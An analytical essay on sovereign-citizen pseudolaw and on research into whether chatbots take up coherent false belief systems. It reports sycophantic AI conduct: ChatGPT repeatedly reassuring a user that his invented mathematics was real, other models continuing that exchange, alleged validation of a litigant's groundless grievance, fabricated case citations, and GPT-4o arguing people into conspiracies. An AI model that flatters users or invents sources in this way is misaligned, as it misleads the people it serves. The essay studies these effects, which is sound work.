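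### An invented legal order

The best-known users of pseudolaw are "sovereign citizens", who emerged in the United States in the early 1990s out of tax protest and far-right politics. In their story, the law was just until a hidden group took over the state and used the law to enslave people. They believe the true law still exists and that anyone who knows the right words can invoke it. Hobbs uses Australian cases to illustrate three common arguments that depend on this story.

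| Argument | Claim | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strawman | A birth certificate creates an artificial person, who owes the taxes and debts | A man convicted of driving without a licence appeared as the owner of "created fictions" bearing his name |
| Consent | Laws bind only people who agree to them, and registering a car or a dog is a hidden contract | A speeding driver said he merely inhabited "an area of land known as Queensland" |
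| Defective authority | A flaw in how the state made its laws leaves them void | The constitution sets the Governor-General's pay in pounds, so every law since decimal currency is invalid |

Pseudolaw also has its own spelling, seals, juries and courts. In 2025, about 50 people met at Old Parliament House in Australia to "indict" 266 public officials for treason and other crimes.

An outsider who knows the story can predict much of what an adherent will say about a fine, a mortgage or a tax bill. But the literature is less coherent than any one version of it. Litigants in three Australian cases all claimed there had been a break in the country's lawful authority, but one dated it to the Treaty of Versailles, another to a 1973 statute on the Queen's title and the third to 1986 legislation. The people who sell pseudolaw also adapt their scripts to each market, for example by adding references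 to Australian statutes to American templates.

### The strawman in court

The strawman argument starts from real law and goes wrong at one step:

1. A company is a legal person separate from its owners, so its debts are not automatically theirs.
2. Birth certificates print names in capital letters.
3. The name in capitals therefore belongs to a second, artificial person, which the state created when it issued the certificate.
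4. Statutes, taxes and court judgments apply only to this artificial person, the strawman.
5. Someone who cuts the connection, for instance by punctuating their name differently or appearing in court as a "flesh and blood man", owes nothing.

The first two statements are true, and the last two follow fairly well from the third. But nothing supports the third, since a certificate that records a birth does not create another person.

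Dennis Meads tried a version of this during his divorce in Alberta. He filed a contract between DENNIS LARRY MEADS and ::Dennis-Larry: Meads::, under which one could pay the other's spousal and child support from a $100 billion account. Associate Chief Justice John Rooke of the Alberta Court of Queen's Bench granted his wife's request for a judge to manage the case. In the same decision, *Meads v. Meads* (2012), Rooke wrote 736 paragraphs on the kind of argument Meads had made, which he named "Organized Pseudolegal Commercial Arguments". The decision became the standard guide to such arguments. *After the Hammer*, a retrospective by Netolitzky, a lawyer at the same court, reports that Meads then dropped the arguments and the divorce ended under ordinary Canadian law.

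Rooke's decision drew on 149 Canadian judgments about pseudolaw, and later searches found another 384 from before it. Courts had rejected the same arguments hundreds of times, but the arguments had no common name and the rebuttals were scattered and hard to find. Many judges thought the litigant before them was a lone eccentric.

According to Hobbs, no court in any country has accepted a pseudolegal argument, although researchers have found adherents in at least 32 countries. Adherents occasionally win something on other grounds, which a careless reader could mistake for support for their theories. In 2022 a New Zealand judge found a genuine claim for breach of contract in submissions full of sovereign citizen theory. An adherent can also win an appeal if a trial judge loses patience and denies them a fair hearing.

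This record is an unusually direct external check because whether a traffic law binds a driver, unlike whether a medicine works, depends largely on whether courts apply it. A legal system can be entirely consistent without being in force anywhere. Adherents can still fit the record into their story, because a court that belonged to a usurped state would rule against them even if they were right.

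### Court filings written with AI

There seems to be no published measurement of how often chatbots endorse pseudolegal arguments. Joe McIntyre, who led a study of pseudolaw in South Australia's courts, has the impression that its rise overlaps with the growing use of generative AI (University of South Australia, 2025). Slaw's *Generative AI and Self Represented Litigants in Canada* (2025) cautions that nobody knows in detail how people without lawyers use these tools, since courts mostly notice when something goes wrong.

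Courts notice invented cases most. National Magazine's *The Missing Defendant in Canada's Fictitious Case Law Crisis* counts 249 fictitious citations in 138 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and mid-April 2026. In 102 of the decisions, the court found or presumed that AI had produced the citations. Seven of the decisions date from 2024, 80 from 2025, and 51 from the first three and a half months of 2026.

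American judges describe similar problems. The Volokh Conspiracy's *$2900 in Sanctions for AI Hallucinations in Filings by Self-Represented Litigant* (2025) reports on a Michigan man whom the court had already warned to verify his citations. In a Maryland case covered by The Daily Record (2026), the plaintiffs demanded a "Complete Reset of these Proceedings" and compared the court to the Star Chamber, an English court notorious for secret trials. A sovereign citizen might make the same comparison, but the judge complained about an "avalanche of filings", frivolous arguments and fabricated authorities, "whether AI-generated or not".

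A chatbot could stop inventing cases by checking that every source it cites exists, and still repeat pseudolaw. Anyone with a legal database can establish that a case doesn't exist. But someone who looks up a pseudolegal citation to Magna Carta or the Australian constitution will find a real document. They then have to read it, and the decisions that interpret it, to see that it doesn't support the conclusion.

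AI can also make a weak case look stronger. TechSpot describes a Minnesota man whose handwritten complaint a court dismissed in under a month. Three months later he returned with a neatly typed complaint and 50 additional filings, which he had prepared with ChatGPT and Claude. Even if a chatbot wrote a filing about strawmen, it might only have been doing what the user asked, so the filing wouldn't show that the chatbot believed in them.

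A better test would not request a document or use the familiar labels. One could ask a model whether registering a car creates a contract with the government, or whether a debt collector must prove that a person consented to a tax. A model that rejects "sovereign citizen arguments" by name but answers yes to these questions would have learned what to say about the label without understanding the law.

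### Questions that invite a false answer

*TruthfulQA* (2021), by Lin, Hilton and Evans, was an early attempt to measure whether models repeat popular falsehoods. It has 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly because of a common misconception, including questions about conspiracy theories. When asked who really caused the attacks of 11 September 2001, OpenAI's GPT-3 answered that the US government did. The best model tested was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, compared with 94 percent for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful. The researchers attributed this to larger models being better at imitating their training text, including its misconceptions.

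However, the questions were a biased sample, because the researchers had used GPT-3's answers to help choose them. Many were also about superstitions that belong to no larger body of doctrine, such as what happens to people who crack their knuckles. Repetition alone, without coherence, could explain the errors on those questions.

Later scores rose, mostly for reasons that reveal little about pretraining. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the GPT-4 base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on this test, and that the large improvement came after further training on human feedback. The questions and answers have also been on the web for years, so new models can learn them. In 2025 Turner and Kurzeja showed that simple rules could pick the right answer in the original multiple-choice version about 80 percent of the time without using the question. A high score today is therefore weak evidence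 of how a model treats misconceptions in general.

### Asking chatbots about conspiracies

Audits of finished chatbots come closer to what users see. *Just Asking Questions* (FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues, 2026) tested seven chatbots in late 2024, including versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Grok. The researchers wrote 5 to 15 questions on each of nine conspiracy theories, as a "casually curious" user might ask them. Some questions were neutral, such as who killed John F. Kennedy, and others assumed the theory, such as why the CIA killed him.

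Five of the theories were old and thoroughly debunked. The other four concerned current events, and some were only days or weeks old. One was that Democrats had created and steered Hurricane Milton, which struck Florida in October 2024. Conspiracists and their critics had written a lot about the old theories but little about the new ones.

How readily the chatbots promoted or rejected a theory varied widely with both the chatbot and the theory. FitzGerald and colleagues infer that developers' safeguards are selective. The safeguards seemed strongest for national traumas, such as the September 11 attacks, and for topics where a wrong answer might look racist, such as the "Great Replacement" theory of a plot to replace white populations. If so, a chatbot's firm rejection of the Great Replacement mostly reflects what developers chose to train against. It doesn't show that the model evaluated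 the theory's sources, or that the theory's literature had no effect in pretraining.

The Kennedy assassination might be a more informative case, because its literature is large, detailed and less offensive. FitzGerald and colleagues suggest that chatbots may waver between fact and speculation about it because of decades of speculative writing. But people have also disputed the official account in Congress and in serious books, so a hedged answer may fairly summarize a real dispute. All seven chatbots in the study are also now obsolete.

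### Connecting unrelated events

A conspiracy theory links events that may have nothing to do with each other. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (Mai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) measured how readily models do this, using two short scenarios. In one, a coworker's emails surge around a decision about a promotion. In the other, business owners visit the same place around the time prices rise. Nine models and 100 people rated how strongly the events were connected on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant "uncertain". People averaged 4.34 and the models 5.37.

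The researchers then changed the evidence for four of the models. In one version, the promotion and pricing decisions came before the emails and the visits. In another, records confirmed the connection.

| Model | Evidence against a connection | Ambiguous evidence | Evidence for a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.60 | 5.89 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.55 | 6.24 | 6.98 |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.62 | 5.94 | 6.61 |
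| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.67 | 4.58 | 6.70 |

GPT-5.2's rating for ambiguous evidence was much closer to its rating for a proven connection than to "uncertain". Asking the models to reason step by step lowered their average rating, but it was still 11 percent above the human average. Mai and colleagues treat any average above 4 as an illusion, which is debatable because a surge of emails just before a promotion is some evidence of influence. The scenarios also have no correct answers, so they can't be used to determine whether people or models judged better.

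The change in timing counts as evidence against the story, but it also makes the story incoherent, because a cause can't come after its effect. The low ratings in the first column could therefore be a response to either problem. A more informative test would keep the story coherent and weaken its support, for example by adding that both reports of the owners' visits came from one rival with a grudge. A model that overweighted coherence would barely lower its rating.

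### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Models can use information about conspiracy theories to weaken people's belief in them. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons over three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and was still that much lower two months later. A professional fact-checker rated 128 of the model's claims and found 127 true and one misleading.

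The model had evidently learned detailed arguments against conspiracy theories, even though its pretraining data included literature promoting them. But the researchers had told it to argue against the theories, so its arguments don't show which side it would have taken without instructions.

In later experiments, reported in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then talked to a chatbot that argued either for it or against it. Three of the experiments, with 2,724 US adults, used GPT-4o. The model without its safeguards raised belief about as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version had very similar effects. The same model can therefore argue persuasively for either side, so its persuasiveness doesn't measure what it believes.

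One condition does provide evidence about what the model represents as true. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate claims, it became much less effective at raising belief in conspiracies. That instruction could work only if the model could tell many of the accurate claims from the inaccurate ones. Learning the conspiracists' arguments had not removed this ability, but the model didn't use it until told to.

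### Home-made theories

Crank science differs from established conspiracy theories because the theory is often new. When a user has just invented a law of physics, everything written about it comes from that user, and no critic has answered it yet. The closest systematic measurements concern false mathematics. For *BrokenMath* (2025), Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev altered recent competition problems to make the statements false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5, the best model they tested, went along with the false statement in 29 percent of cases. Newer models are far stronger at mathematics, so the rate is probably lower today. The result also shows that a model can accept a false claim stated in a single sentence, with no supporting theory.

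In a long conversation, a chatbot can also help build the theory itself. In August 2025 The New York Times reported on Allan Brooks, a recruiter near Toronto who spent about 300 hours over three weeks discussing a new kind of mathematics with ChatGPT. The chatbot named the theory, suggested applications for it and told him the theory could break encryption. He asked more than 50 times whether any of this was real, and it kept reassuring him. When he later described the theory to Google's Gemini, it put the chance that the theory was true at close to zero.

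When the newspaper gave parts of the original conversation to a version of Gemini and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both continued it much as ChatGPT had. Gemini's scepticism towards a fresh description of the theory therefore didn't simply reflect better judgment. The accumulated conversation drew agreement even from models that had taken no part in it. One case can't establish how often this happens, but it shows that a chatbot's verdict on a theory can depend on how the theory is presented.

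### Absorbing a canon or agreeing with a user

A chatbot may endorse a false system because it learned the system from training text or because it is giving way to a user who argues for it, a tendency known as sycophancy. Most evidence from deployed chatbots doesn't separate these causes. *The Illusion of Agreement with ChatGPT* (2026) collects users' accounts of ChatGPT reinforcing false beliefs, including one about a friend who developed delusions after talking with it for a long time. These accounts don't show how common the problem is or what the model would have said to someone else.

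A lawsuit against OpenAI raises the same difficulty. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, describes how the insurer Nippon Life sued the company in March 2026 over a former employee, Graciela Dela Torre, who had settled a disability claim and later regretted it. According to Product Law Perspective's *AI Assisted Pro Se Litigation* (2026), the insurer alleges that ChatGPT validated her distrust of her own lawyer, helped her try to reopen the case and generated over 60 filings after a judge refused. If the allegations are true, the chatbot helped build an elaborate case with little support, but agreeing with her grievance would have been enough to produce that result, even without a false legal doctrine in its training data.

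In a long conversation, the text the model continues also includes its own earlier answers. If it has already named a theory and listed its applications, the most consistent continuation is to keep treating the theory as real. The user and the model then seem to be two sources that agree, but their agreement isn't independent evidence, because the model's contributions all derive from the user's first idea.

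A user who takes the chatbot's approval as a second opinion is therefore counting one source twice. Suppose a homemade theory has a 1 percent chance of being right, and a chatbot approves 90 percent of correct theories but also 80 percent of wrong ones. Its approval raises the chance to 1.1 percent. If it approved only 5 percent of wrong theories, its approval would raise the chance to 15 percent.

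An experiment could separate the two effects by varying who holds the theory and how long the conversation has lasted. A researcher would present the same pseudolegal argument to a model as the user's own belief, as a stranger's and as a court opponent's, both in a new conversation and after fifty friendly exchanges. If the model endorsed the argument in every condition, that would point to training, whereas endorsing it only as the user's own belief, and more so in long conversations, would point to sycophancy. In some of the long conversations, the earlier exchanges should be about something else, so that the researcher can distinguish the effect of a coherent case built up over many exchanges from the effect of long acquaintance with the user.

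### Why famous canons are a weak test

A chatbot's rejection of chemtrails, the supposed spraying of harmful substances from aircraft, is weak evidence about how it weighs coherence. There is far more accurate text about aircraft and weather than there is chemtrail literature, and in Krestnikov's experiments models favored the larger of two equally coherent systems. An audit that only counts endorsements could miss even a strong effect of coherence. Suppose 5 percent of the relevant text supports a theory, and its coherence triples the odds that a model gives it. The model's probability would rise from 5 to about 14 percent, and it would still reject the theory whenever anyone asked.

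Established knowledge is also coherent. Contract law is at least as coherent as the pseudolegal strawman theory, and courts apply it every day. A model that judged claims only by their coherence might still favor the real law.

Training data on well-known fringe theories also includes rebuttals. *Meads v. Meads* reproduces some of the husband's documents in its appendices, and Netolitzky notes that other courts increasingly do the same. A model trained on these judgments learns the doctrine and its refutation together, much as it learns about Hogwarts from articles that call the school fictional. Developers can also use later training to teach a model to reject the theories that would embarrass them most.

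Less famous doctrines would make a better test, and pseudolaw has many because its sellers adapt one set of arguments to many countries. A researcher could ask a model about the strawman doctrine in Canada, where judges have published hundreds of rejections, and in a country whose courts have published few. If the model accepted the doctrine more often for the second country, that would suggest it depends on local rebuttals, though it might also know less about that country's law. Questions about ordinary contracts and traffic rules in both countries would help separate these explanations.

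The model should also not yet have been trained by its developers to answer safely, such as an Olmo 3 base model. Researchers could count the documents for and against many fringe doctrines in its training text, rate how well the supporting documents for each doctrine fit together, and check whether the more coherent doctrines get more probability than their share of the text predicts. More coherent doctrines will often be better known, so researchers would need to compare pairs with similar amounts of text and similar initial plausibility.
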